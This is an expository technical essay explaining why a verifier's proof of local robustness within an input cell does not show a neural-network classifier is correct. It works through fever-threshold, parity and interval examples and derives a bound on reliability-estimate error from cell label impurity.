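# Why local robustness within an input cell does not establish correctness

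## Classifiers, cells and what a robustness verifier proves

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph, it might output "dog", "cat" or "horse". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples. Nobody can tell how these networks will behave by reading their code. Before a classifier is used in a vehicle or a medical device, somebody has to estimate how often it will be wrong there. One family of reliability models bases this estimate on local robustness, meaning that the classifier gives the same output for every input in a small region. These models divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, evaluate the classifier in each cell and add up the results.

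A classifier can be robust and still be wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input. It is perfectly robust because no change to the input can alter its output, but it cannot tell dogs from cats. Ordinary networks with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how often their robustness can be proved. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random numbers used to start training. All ten classified about 99.5% of test images correctly, but the share of images for which Le and Cao could prove robustness at one small radius averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

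The true label of an input is the class it belongs to, regardless of the classifier's output. A labelling oracle is whoever or whatever supplies that label, such as a panel of radiologists for X-rays, a written specification for a control signal, or a simulator that recorded where it placed a pedestrian. Oracles cost money and make mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes an actual failure from the judgement that a failure occurred, because the judging procedure can miss failures and can also reject acceptable outputs. A seed is an example that an oracle has labelled and around which an engineer examines other inputs.

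Defining "around" requires a measure of distance, and the usual choice for images is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any one pixel. For example, one grey image has four pixels with brightness values 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.40, and a second has values 0.23, 0.48, 0.90 and 0.45. The pixels differ by 0.03, 0.02, 0 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.05. Changing all four pixels by 0.05 would give the same distance, while changing just one by 0.06 would give a larger distance. The norm ball of radius 0.05 around the first image contains every image at distance 0.05 or less. In this norm the ball is a box, since each pixel can rise or fall by up to 0.05 independently of the others.

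Such boxes hold too many images for anyone to run the classifier on all of them. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. If none of these numbers is near either end of the scale, a radius of two steps leaves each one five possible values. The box then contains 5 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 2,148 digits.

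### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output is constant over a region of inputs, without checking each input individually. The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines the network as locally robust at an input x if every x′ in a ball of a given radius around x gets the same output as x. The verifier takes the network, the input x, the radius and a list of the pixels that may change. It returns one of three answers: proved, a counterexample (an input in the ball with a different output), or undecided.

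The verifier proves robustness by bounding the gaps between scores. Suppose that at the seed the score for "dog" is 4.1 and the score for its nearest rival, "cat", is 1.3, a gap of 2.8. The verifier computes a lower bound on this gap that holds over the whole ball, and does the same for every other rival. If the smallest of these bounds is 0.6, "dog" has the highest score everywhere in the ball and the proof is complete. If it is −0.2, the result is inconclusive, because the true gap may still be positive throughout the ball. The leading tools then split the problem into two easier ones, bound each part again, and search for a counterexample as they go. They stop when every part has a positive bound, when they find a counterexample, or when time runs out.

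The annual competition for such tools shows what they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on benchmarks with networks of up to 138 million parameters, though size is only one source of difficulty. The proposer of one benchmark ran α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, on 60,000 robustness queries about six much smaller image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds for each query. The tool left 2,994 queries undecided, about 5% overall and 14% for one of the six networks.

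The query does not include the true label of any input except, in some formulations, the seed. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the problem by a network, an input, that input's correct class and a region around it, so one label stands for the entire region. The MetaRoom competition benchmark does the same for a camera that moves or turns very slightly in a room, by a hundredth of a millimetre in one example. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the required output is the label at the camera's starting position.

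*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a verification problem in the standard form, as a network with one condition on its inputs and one on its outputs. The output condition can require the label "dog", but it can't require the correct label for each input, because correctness also depends on the input. An engineer who had a formula for the true label could build it into the problem, but nobody has such a formula for photographs, which is why people train classifiers.

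The verification papers use the same words in other senses. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban use "true class" for the network's own output at the original input. Troxell and colleagues use "ground-truth label" for whether the network is actually robust in a given test problem, not for what a picture shows. Le and Cao use "seeds" for the random numbers that start the training.

### How often a classifier will be wrong in use

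A reliability estimate needs something that no verifier provides, namely how often each kind of input will turn up. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the classifier will meet in use. The idea comes from software engineering, where it explains how two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates. From the profile follows the quantity that the cell models estimate, the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. For a list of separate inputs x, it is

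pmi = sum over all x of [probability of x in use] × [1 if the classifier is wrong on x, 0 if it is right].

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) interpret pmi as the long-run proportion of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when inputs are drawn independently from the profile.

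A classifier that always answers "dog" has a probability of misclassification per input (pmi) of 0.05 at a kennel where 95 of every 100 photographs show dogs, and 0.60 at a veterinary clinic where 40 of every 100 do. A verifier would return "proved" for every seed and every radius in both places.

The direct way to estimate pmi is to draw inputs from the operational profile, have an oracle label each one, and count the classifier's errors. This works, but it requires many labelled inputs when errors are rare. To claim with 95% confidence that pmi is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 labelled inputs with no errors, and more if any errors occur.

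### The cell model

The cell model splits the problem into parts. A cell is one of the small regions into which the model divides the input space, such that every input falls into exactly one of them. When distance is the L-infinity norm, a cell with equal sides is itself a norm ball around its own centre, so the methods for checking balls carry over. Each cell i has two numbers. The first, Opᵢ, is the probability that the next input in use falls in that cell. The second, λᵢ, is the probability that the classifier gets an input wrong, given that the input came from that cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues call λᵢ the cell's unastuteness, astuteness being robustness measured against the true label. With m cells,

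pmi = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

As arithmetic this is beyond dispute. It is the ordinary rule for averaging over cases, and it holds for any division of the input space. A small example has three cells:

| Cell | Operational probability | Probability of misclassification | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.025 |

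The classifier will misclassify one input in forty, a pmi of 0.025. Cell C receives only one input in twenty but causes four fifths of the errors. A plain average of the three misclassification probabilities would be 0.14, which is far too pessimistic because it gives the rare cell C the same weight as cell A. If the same classifier is used where the operational probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, its pmi falls to 0.0058 without any change to the network.

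A verifier can help establish the zero for cell A. If it proves that the output is constant across the cell, and that output is the true label everywhere in the cell, then λ is 0. For a cell without such a proof, the model needs a proportion. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares two questions: whether any input in a region changes the output, and what share of randomly perturbed inputs do so. An engineer can estimate the share by running the classifier on random inputs from the cell and counting the outputs that differ from the cell's label. Neither the proof nor the sampling requires an oracle again once the cell has its label.

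Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the model on points in a unit square, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimated the operational profile from the density of the available data. The unweighted average of λ over the cells was 0.0030, and weighting by the profile raised it to 0.0049. They attribute the rise to errors clustering at the border between the classes, which runs through the part of the square where the profile is densest. The same classifier was wrong on 1.8% of ordinary test points, more than three times the model's estimate. Since the model assumes that the data are a random sample from the operational profile, the test error and the weighted average are two estimates of the same pmi. The gap might come from chance in the test set, smoothing of the profile, or mislabelled cells, and the published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

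Engineers still have a good reason to want the model, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a way of enlarging the test set. Each seed gives rise to many new test cases around it, all of which take the seed's label. A thousand seeds with 10,000 sampled neighbours each yield ten million test results from only a thousand labels. A verifier's proof goes further and covers every input in its region. The operational profile is cheaper to obtain than labels, since unlabelled recordings from the field are enough to estimate it. The remaining expense is mostly computing time, which Zhao and colleagues consider the less costly part because hardware keeps improving.

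The saving depends on each cell having one true label. Dividing an input space into parts and weighting them by use does not generally require this. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same kind of division to groups of language models and requires only that the tasks within a part be similar in difficulty, so two tasks in one part may have different right answers. The cell model for classifiers does require a single label, because it applies the label of one input to all its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that all inputs in a sufficiently small cell share one true label, because pictures of different classes are well separated in the image collections people have measured. If some inputs in cell A belonged to another class, a constant output would be wrong on all of them, and the table would still show a zero.

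## Constant output, agreement with the seed's label, and correctness

Researchers use "robust" for at least three properties of a classifier, only one of which is correctness. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions by what each one compares the classifier's output with. Let h(x) be the output at an input x, and c(x) the true label of x. If x is the seed and x′ is any input in the region around it, h(x′) can be compared with the output at the seed, h(x), the true label of the seed, c(x), or the true label of x′ itself, c(x′).

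| Property | Condition on every x′ in the region | Other names | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | h(x′) = h(x) | prediction change | none |
| Agreement with the seed's label | h(x′) = c(x) | corrupted instance, constant-in-the-ball | the seed's |
| Correctness | h(x′) = c(x′) | error region, exact-in-the-ball | every input's |

The "ball" names come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019). "Constant-in-the-ball" is easy to misread, because the output must equal the seed's true label throughout the ball, not just be constant.

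Diochnos and colleagues turn each property into a risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn seed has at least one input in its region that breaks the condition. For correctness at radius r, the risk is

Pr over seeds x [ some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ].

Replacing c(x′) with c(x) or h(x) gives the other two risks. At radius zero, the region contains only the seed, so the constant-output risk is 0 for every classifier, while the risks that use c(x) and c(x′) equal the ordinary error rate.

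### The three properties on one example

Suppose a hospital counts a temperature of 38.0 °C or more as a fever. A classifier reads a temperature and outputs "fever" or "normal". The hospital's rule is the labelling oracle, so it gives the true label of any input. Each cell extends 0.2 degrees to either side of its seed. The cell around 37.0 is pure because every temperature in it is normal. The cell around 37.9 is mixed because it runs from 37.7 to 38.1 and so includes both normal and fever temperatures.

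| Seed and cell | Classifier | Output at the seed | Constant output | Agrees with the seed's label | Correct over the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.0, pure | always "normal" | right | yes | yes | yes |
| 37.0, pure | always "fever" | wrong | yes | no | no |
| 37.0, pure | "fever" from 37.1 up | right | no | no | no |
| 37.9, mixed | always "normal" | right | yes | yes | no |
| 37.9, mixed | always "fever" | wrong | yes | no | no |
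| 37.9, mixed | "fever" from 38.0 up | right | no | no | yes |

In the pure cell, the last two columns match in every row, and they would match for any other classifier. Purity means that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the cell, so "h(x′) = c(x)" and "h(x′) = c(x′)" are the same condition.

In a mixed cell, no classifier can both agree with the seed's label everywhere and be correct everywhere. Some x′ in the cell has a true label different from c(x), and the single output h(x′) cannot equal both. A classifier that agrees with the seed's label throughout the cell must therefore be wrong at x′.

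Because the seed belongs to its own cell, a classifier agrees with the seed's label throughout the cell exactly when its output is constant there and it classifies the seed correctly. Once a verifier has proved that the output is constant, an engineer needs only the seed's true label to check agreement. To then establish correctness throughout the cell, the engineer must also know that the cell is pure, meaning that all its inputs have the same true label.

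Diochnos and colleagues call these two assumptions "initial correctness" and "truth proximity". They accept that both can hold in natural cases. For example, if people supply the true labels and every image in the region looks the same to them, the true label does not change. But they stress that neither assumption holds in general.

### Where the true labelling function fails the test

In the last row of the table, the hospital's own rule fails two of the three tests. Gourdeau and colleagues show that this can happen at every input. Their example is a parity function, which adds up the bits at certain relevant positions in a string of zeros and ones and outputs 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. If the relevant positions are the first and the third, the string 1011 has a sum of 2 and the label 0. Flipping its first bit gives 0011, with a sum of 1 and the label 1. Flipping any one relevant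 bit of any string changes its true label.

Now let the classifier be the parity function itself, so it is never wrong. Let the region around a seed contain every string that differs from the seed in at most one bit. Every seed then has a neighbour where the output differs from the seed's label, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is 1, the worst possible value, while the exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.

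Gourdeau (2023) points out in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that a classifier that ignores its input does better on the constant-in-the-ball measure. If all strings are equally likely, half of them have the label 0. A classifier that always outputs 0 agrees with the seed's label everywhere in the ball around each of those seeds, so its risk is 1/2. Choosing between the two classifiers by this measure would therefore favour one that is wrong half the time over one that is always right.

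Parity is an extreme case because the label changes next to every input, but Gourdeau proves that the same reversal occurs for much simpler rules. For example, a rule might label a string "yes" only when three particular bits are all 1. Among random strings, one in eight is a "yes", and three in eight miss it by a single bit. Flipping one bit can change the true label in both groups, so the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2 at a radius of one flip. A classifier that always answers "no" has a risk of 1/8, because it disagrees with the seed's label only at the "yes" seeds.

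The opposite failure is the one that matters for reliability. Gourdeau and colleagues draw a case in which the classifier's boundary avoids the regions around all the seeds, but the true boundary cuts through some of them. The classifier is right at every seed and constant around each one, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is zero. But it is wrong on inputs in those regions that lie beyond the true boundary, just as the classifier that always outputs "normal" is wrong between 38.0 and 38.1 degrees. They call the two risks incomparable because either can be zero while the other is positive.

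Diochnos and colleagues calculated how much the measures can differ for rules that require every bit in a particular set to be 1. They measured robustness as the average number of bits one must flip before the classifier fails. Suppose the true rule requires 5 particular bits to be 1, and a classifier has learned a rule that requires those 5 and 95 others. By their formula, it takes about 50 flips on average to change this classifier's output, so the classifier looks very robust.

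An input that the classifier gets wrong is much closer. Setting the five bits to 1 makes the true label "yes", but the classifier outputs "no" because some of the other 95 bits are almost certainly 0. On average, 2.5 of the five bits in a random string are already 1, so it takes about 2.5 flips to reach an error. Find-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces overly strict rules like this for many targets. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition whenever the question is whether the classifier is wrong.

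### Why evaluators use the seed's label

Evaluators test for agreement with the seed's label instead of correctness mainly because it requires less information. They need only the classifier and one true label, which they already have. Testing for correctness requires an oracle that can label inputs outside the data set. Gourdeau and colleagues note that even such an oracle may not be enough when inputs are real numbers, because a region then contains infinitely many of them. An evaluator would have to assume something about the true labelling function, such as a wide margin between the classes. Agreement with the seed's label can also be tested when the same input can have different labels, so that no true labelling function exists.

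Recent work gives the same reason. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates "relevant" changes to an input, which alter its true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which do not. She defines a measure that accounts for relevant changes but sets it aside because the true class is usually unavailable outside the training set. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) argues that certifying correctness would require ground truth available to the model at runtime, and that "no current paradigm comes close". This claim is too strong for a task like the fever example, where a formula supplies the true label, but it is fair for classifying photographs.

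For some purposes, though, the seed's label is the right standard. In the "corrupted instance" setting, the classifier receives a damaged version of an input and has to recover the label of the original. Suppose the hospital's thermometer can be off by 0.2 degrees. A patient whose temperature is really 37.9 might produce a reading of 38.1, but the right answer is still "normal". A classifier that answers "normal" for every reading from 37.7 to 38.1 does what the hospital wants for this patient.

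In the cell model, the inputs in a cell are separate inputs that may turn up in use, each with its own true label, rather than damaged copies of the seed. Every one that the classifier gets wrong adds to the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). If the next patient really has a temperature of 38.1, "normal" is an error, however close that patient is to the one at 37.9. Agreement with the seed's label is evidence about pmi only to the extent that the other inputs in the cell share that true label.

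Gourdeau recommends the seed-label definition for problems where a margin separates the classes, and the exact definition for problems where inputs near the boundary may be common. She thinks pictures of boats and dogs generally have such a margin but handwritten digits may not, since a few strokes turn a three into an eight.

### Astuteness in the cell models

The cell models take their measure of correctness, astuteness, from earlier work on robustness. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines it as the fraction of examples that a classifier gets right and that lie at least r from the nearest input with a different output. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier g astute at an input x with label y if g(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball around x. Both definitions describe agreement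 with the seed's label and don't refer to the true labels of nearby inputs.

Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues turn this yes-or-no property into a proportion. For a cell and a label y, they define

R(cell, y) = the probability that the classifier outputs y, given that the input comes from that cell.

The operational profile determines how likely each input in the cell is. If y is the true label, R is the cell's astuteness, and the unastuteness is λ = 1 − R. If one input in a thousand gets an output other than y, the cell's astuteness is 0.999. Under the definition Yang and colleagues use, a classifier with even one such input in the ball is not astute at the seed.

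The formula has room for only one label per cell. Dong and colleagues describe astuteness as the conditional reliability of the region, meaning the probability that the classifier is right on an input from there. To get that probability in every cell, one would have to compare each output with the input's own true label:

probability of being right = the probability that h(x) = c(x), given that x comes from that cell.

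If the cell is pure, c(x) equals y throughout and the two expressions agree. If it is mixed, they can differ in either direction. Assume that all temperatures in the cell from 37.7 to 38.1 are equally likely, and that the cell takes the label "normal" from its seed:

| Classifier | Astuteness by the formula | Unastuteness λ | Actual probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| always "normal" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
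| "fever" from 38.0 up | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The formula assigns an error rate of 0% to the classifier that misses every fever in the cell and 25% to the one that makes no mistakes. When summed over many cells, overestimates and underestimates might partly cancel out, but nothing guarantees it. For a cell whose constant output matches its assigned label, λ is 0, so the estimate, if wrong, is too optimistic.

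Both groups warn that robustness supports a reliability claim only when y is the ground truth. This warning covers a wrongly classified seed and the classifier that always answers "dog", but not a mixed cell, where no single y is the ground truth for every input. Both groups rule out mixed cells only by assuming that each cell has one ground-truth label.

### Two conditions, of which evaluators check one

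Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, build the missing requirement into the definition of robustness. For an example x with label y and a region around it, they require two things:

- no input x′ in the region gets an output other than y;
- no input x′ in the region that can occur with a label y′ gets an output other than y′.

The first condition is agreement with the seed's label, and the second is correctness across the region. Zhang and Sun conclude that robustness requires general correctness in the region, not just local consistency. Since no classifier can satisfy both conditions in a mixed cell, their definition makes robustness impossible there.

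The correctness condition also differs from the error-region definition in that it covers only inputs that have some probability of occurring with the label in question. This matters for reliability because most of the pixel combinations in a ball around a photograph may never come out of a camera, and an error on one of them would not add to pmi. If an input can occur with two different labels, no output satisfies the condition.

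After setting out both conditions, Zhang and Sun note that existing studies use only the seed-label condition to evaluate certified robust accuracy, the share of test examples with a proof of robustness. They give the usual reason, that evaluators use the label of x because a neighbour's true label is sometimes unknown. They acknowledge that this does not check whether the prediction at x′ is correct, and that the resulting accuracies can exceed the upper bounds they derive from the full definition. They also count an example as certified in their own experiments when it meets the seed-label condition.

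A definition can also depart from correctness by being too lenient. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) does not count a changed input as adversarial if the change alters the label given by a reference classifier, which serves as the oracle. Under this definition, the hospital's rule does not fail for giving the correct label at 38.1. The classifier that always answers "normal" also passes in the cell around 37.9, because its only errors there are on temperatures where the true label has changed. Someone studying attacks may want that exemption, but in a reliability estimate it removes exactly the errors that go unnoticed in a mixed cell.

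### "No change of output" and "no misclassification"

Verification papers use "local robustness" for both properties they can check. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) requires the output to match the seed's label throughout the ball. Le and Cao require it only to match the network's own output at the seed, yet they motivate verification by the need to be sure that a model will not fail. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), the "class label" of an input is the class with the network's highest score. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the robustness query is whether the predicted class changes, but the paper uses "misclassification" for the condition that the verifier looks for.

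The shift in wording is easiest to follow in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026), a paper about running several verifiers in sequence, from the least to the most computationally demanding. The paper defines y as the class the network scores highest at the input x, but a few lines later calls y the true class. It then defines x as certifiably robust if y outscores every other class throughout the ball, and concludes that no perturbation in the ball "leads to misclassification".

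If the network classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, and "cat" has the highest score throughout the ball, the photograph is certifiably robust under this definition. Yet the network misclassifies every image in the ball that still shows a dog. Maleki and colleagues also define true robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs that are robust. Taken literally, this means that a classifier that always outputs "dog" has 100% true robust accuracy.

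An evaluator can partly fix this problem by discarding the images that the network misclassifies before running the verifier. The network's output at each remaining seed is then the seed's true label, so proving that the output is constant across the ball also proves that it matches that label throughout the ball. "No misclassification" is still a stronger claim than the verifier has proved, because the ball may contain inputs whose true label differs from the seed's.

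## The argument from a verified cell to a correct cell

A verified cell contains no misclassifications if three premises hold:

1. Constant output: the classifier gives the same output for every input in the cell.
2. Correct seed: that output is the seed's true label.
3. Label purity: every input in the cell has the same true label as the seed.

Let h be the classifier's output, c the true label, x the seed and x′ any other input in the cell. The whole argument then fits on one line, with one premise for each equals sign:

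h(x′) = h(x) = c(x) = c(x′).

The argument is valid, so support for its conclusion depends on the evidence for its premises. Suppose a classifier takes numbers from 0 to 1, and the true label is A below 0.53 and B from 0.53 upwards. One cell runs from 0.5 to 0.6, and the inputs in it are spread evenly. Its seed is at 0.55, where the true label is B, so the reliability model assumes the true label is B throughout the cell. If the classifier outputs B throughout the cell, its output is constant and correct at the seed, but it is wrong on every input from 0.5 up to 0.53, which is 30% of the inputs in the cell.

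### The evidence for each premise

A robustness verifier proves that a network gives the same answer throughout a cell. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that each query in the competition describes a counterexample, and that the property holds if no input fits the description. For the example cell, a counterexample would be any input between 0.5 and 0.6 at which A scores at least as high as B. A perfect classifier, which switches from A to B at 0.53, would fail this check because it scores A higher at 0.52. The organisers test a disputed counterexample by running the network on it. That test would confirm 0.52 as a counterexample, although A is the correct answer there.

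Constant output can also follow from the way a network is built. *Lipschitz Thinking* covers networks whose scores cannot change by more than a known constant L times the distance the input moves. If distance is measured as the largest change to any one input number, and the top score leads the next by g, the lead cannot disappear within a distance of g/(2L), because the top score falls by at most L times the distance and any other score rises by at most the same amount. A lead of 0.8 with L = 4 guarantees a constant output out to a distance of 0.1. The calculation uses only L and the scores at the seed, so a network that is confidently wrong at the seed is guaranteed to stay wrong nearby.

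A labelled test example shows whether the classifier is right on the seed. The field's usual score, robust accuracy, covers only these first two premises. *Lipschitz Thinking* defines it as the probability that the classifier is right on a random example and constant around it.

Constant output across a cell is weak evidence that the seed is classified correctly. *RAT* (2025) finds that misclassified inputs tend to be closer than correctly classified ones to a point where the output changes. This helps identify doubtful seeds, but it does not establish the true labels in the rest of the cell.

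Even the seed's label can be hard to establish. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking was necessary, so assessors must reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad assume the resulting labels are credible and do not model errors in them. Because they label each decision separately, however, they don't need to assume that similar inputs share a label.

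Their made-up log of such decisions shows how a small change in input might change the label. In one record, the car is travelling at 14.9 metres per second, 23.1 metres from another object and closing at 7.5 metres per second, and the right answer is to intervene. In the next record, the three numbers are 14.8, 22.4 and 7.3, and the right answer is to allow the manoeuvre. The monitor's full input includes more than these numbers, but a cell defined by them alone and spanning one metre of distance could hold both records.

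Establishing label purity therefore requires evidence about the world. Suppose the true label in the first example changed at 0.49 instead of 0.53. The network, the verifier's proof and the seed's label would all stay the same, but the network, which outputs B throughout the cell, would now be right on all of it. The proof and the test result therefore can't show which case holds. To decide between them, an engineer needs more labels, a specification, or some other reason to believe that the true label does not change within the cell. Dong and colleagues write that formal methods guarantee whether a model will misclassify any input in a small region, but this is true only if the region is pure.

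### Verification around correctly classified seeds

In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) ensured that the seed was classified correctly, but not that every input in the cell had the same correct label. They verified two small networks that help detect faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it. One looks for type C faults and the other for type D. Each outputs either "no fault" or an urgency level from 1 to 3.

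The networks read histograms computed from a recording of the wheel's speed and friction. For each recording, Longuet and colleagues made ten disturbed copies, for example by adding noise or deleting measurements, and computed a histogram from each. They then took the lowest and highest value of each bar as the limits of an envelope. The verifier Marabou checked whether any histogram within these limits would change the network's output. The networks have only ten hidden neurons each, so Marabou could settle every query. The proof covers the envelope, which may leave out some histograms the disturbance could produce and include others it could not.

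Longuet and colleagues ran this check only on recordings that the algorithm had classified correctly. They did not check whether a histogram elsewhere in the envelope might belong to a wheel at a different urgency level. They had little reason to check this for noise or lost data, because a damaged recording should keep the original's label, as with the inaccurate thermometer.

The omission matters most in the tests that multiplied a whole recording by a constant. Changes of more than about 2% often altered the output, but the networks did much better when judged only on whether they detected a fault at any level. Many of the altered outputs were therefore moves between urgency levels. The C3 histograms show larger friction changes than the C1 histograms, so scaling up a C1 recording moves it towards the more urgent classes. A changed output could then be an error or the right answer, depending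 on where engineers set the boundary between levels.

Keeping only correctly classified recordings also discards evidence about purity. If the output is constant over a region and correct at the seed, any labelled example in the region with a different true label is misclassified. Removing misclassified examples therefore removes those that could show that the region is mixed. In this case the algorithm misclassified many recordings, putting 19% of level 2 D faults at level 3 and 14% of level 3 D faults at level 2.

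### How often a constant output is wrong

The impurity q of a cell is the share of its operational probability on inputs whose true label differs from the cell's label. In the example, the cell's label is B and q is 0.3. If the output is constant and equal to the cell's label, the classifier is wrong exactly where the true label differs, so

probability of error = q.

If the output is constant but differs from the cell's label, the classifier is wrong wherever the cell's label is the true one. That is a share of 1 − q. It may be wrong elsewhere too if the cell contains a third label, so

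probability of error ≥ 1 − q.

A classifier that outputs A throughout the example cell is wrong on 70% of it.

If two true labels both have positive probability in a cell, a classifier whose output is proven constant there must make errors, because a constant output can match only one label. Its lowest possible error rate in the cell is 1 minus the share of the most common label, which it reaches only by outputting that label, and a better verifier cannot lower this rate.

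Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make the same point with distances. They measure how far an input is from the nearest one with a different true label. For the seed at 0.55, this distance is 0.02. A classifier that labels the seed correctly and gives the same output everywhere within a larger distance must misclassify some input in that range. They call such an input an invariance adversarial example, meaning that its true label differs from the seed's although the classifier's output is the same. They note that the usual search for nearby inputs that change the output assumes that the true label stays the same within the distance searched.

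Finding a better measure of distance can be as hard as the classification task itself. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for measures aligned with the oracle, meaning that every input is closer to all inputs with its own true label than to any input with another. With such a measure and one labelled example from each class, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Small cells require less, since true labels need to agree only over short distances, but someone must still show that they do.

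Label purity is a stronger condition than is necessary for a reliability estimate, since inputs that never occur in use do not affect the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones whose first two bits always match in use, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. Either way, flipping that bit changes the true label, so a region that contains all one-bit changes to a string is never pure. But strings whose first two bits differ never occur in use, so q is 0, which is enough for estimating pmi.

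### A bound for any classifier

In many cells the output is not constant, and the model uses the proportion λ of inputs whose output differs from the cell's label. Call λ the measured error. The true error e is the probability that the output differs from the input's own true label. If the cell's label is y, every input falls into one of five groups:

| True label | Output | Counts towards measured error λ | Counts towards true error e |
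|---|---|---|---|
| y | y | no | no |
| y | another label | yes | yes |
| not y | y | no | yes |
| not y | the true label | yes | no |
| not y | some third label | yes | yes |

The two errors differ in only two of these groups. When the true label is not y but the output is y, the classifier makes an error that λ misses. When the true label is not y and the output matches it, λ counts a correct answer as an error. Hence

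e − λ = probability of missed errors − probability of correct answers counted as errors.

All these inputs have a true label other than y, so their combined probability is at most q. The true error therefore differs from the measured error by at most q:

λ − q ≤ e ≤ λ + q.

The bound does not depend on how the cell got its label. A mislabelled seed simply makes q larger.

Gourdeau and colleagues use the related fact that wherever two labelling rules disagree, any classifier must disagree with at least one of them. If one rule gives the true label and the other gives the cell's label, then e + λ is at least q, so the measured error and the true error cannot both be small in a cell with large impurity. If the measured error is 0, the true error is exactly q, as it is for a constant output.

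The example cell has q = 0.3 and an operational probability of 0.2. Multiplying each error by 0.2 gives its contribution to pmi:

| Output in the cell | Measured error λ | Measured contribution | True error e | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| A, then B from 0.515 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| A, then B from 0.53 (perfect) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
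| A, then B from 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| A throughout | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

As in the fever example, the model assigns an error of 0 to the constant classifier, which actually adds 0.06 to pmi, and an error of 0.06 to the perfect one. The estimate is right for the classifier that switches at 0.515, but only by coincidence. The model counts errors between 0.5 and 0.515, where the classifier is correct, and omits the real errors between 0.515 and 0.53.

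Impurity can also make an estimate too low even when engineers intend it to be cautious. For proofs that cover only part of a cell, Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues suggest setting λ conservatively from the proportion covered. Both groups equate λ with the covered share, but since λ is an error rate, they must mean the uncovered share. Suppose a verifier proves that the output is B from 0.51 to 0.6, which leaves 10% of the cell uncovered. The cautious value of λ is then 0.1, but if the classifier outputs B throughout the cell, its true error is 0.3. Adding q to the cautious value gives 0.4, a valid upper bound.

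### The bound for the whole model

Adding up the cells, each weighted by its operational probability, gives a bound for the whole model. Let

Q = Op₁q₁ + Op₂q₂ + … + Opₘqₘ.

Q is the probability that the next input in use has a true label different from its cell's label. Since the model's estimate of each cell's error is off by at most qᵢ, its value for pmi is off by at most Q. If all the other cells in the example are pure, Q is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. When the model gives a pmi of 0.001, the true value could then be as high as 0.061.

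In the extreme case, a verifier proves that the output is constant within each cell, and that output always matches the cell's label. The model then gives a pmi of 0, but the true pmi is exactly Q. Further sampling inside the cells and stronger verifiers give better values of λ but do not change Q.

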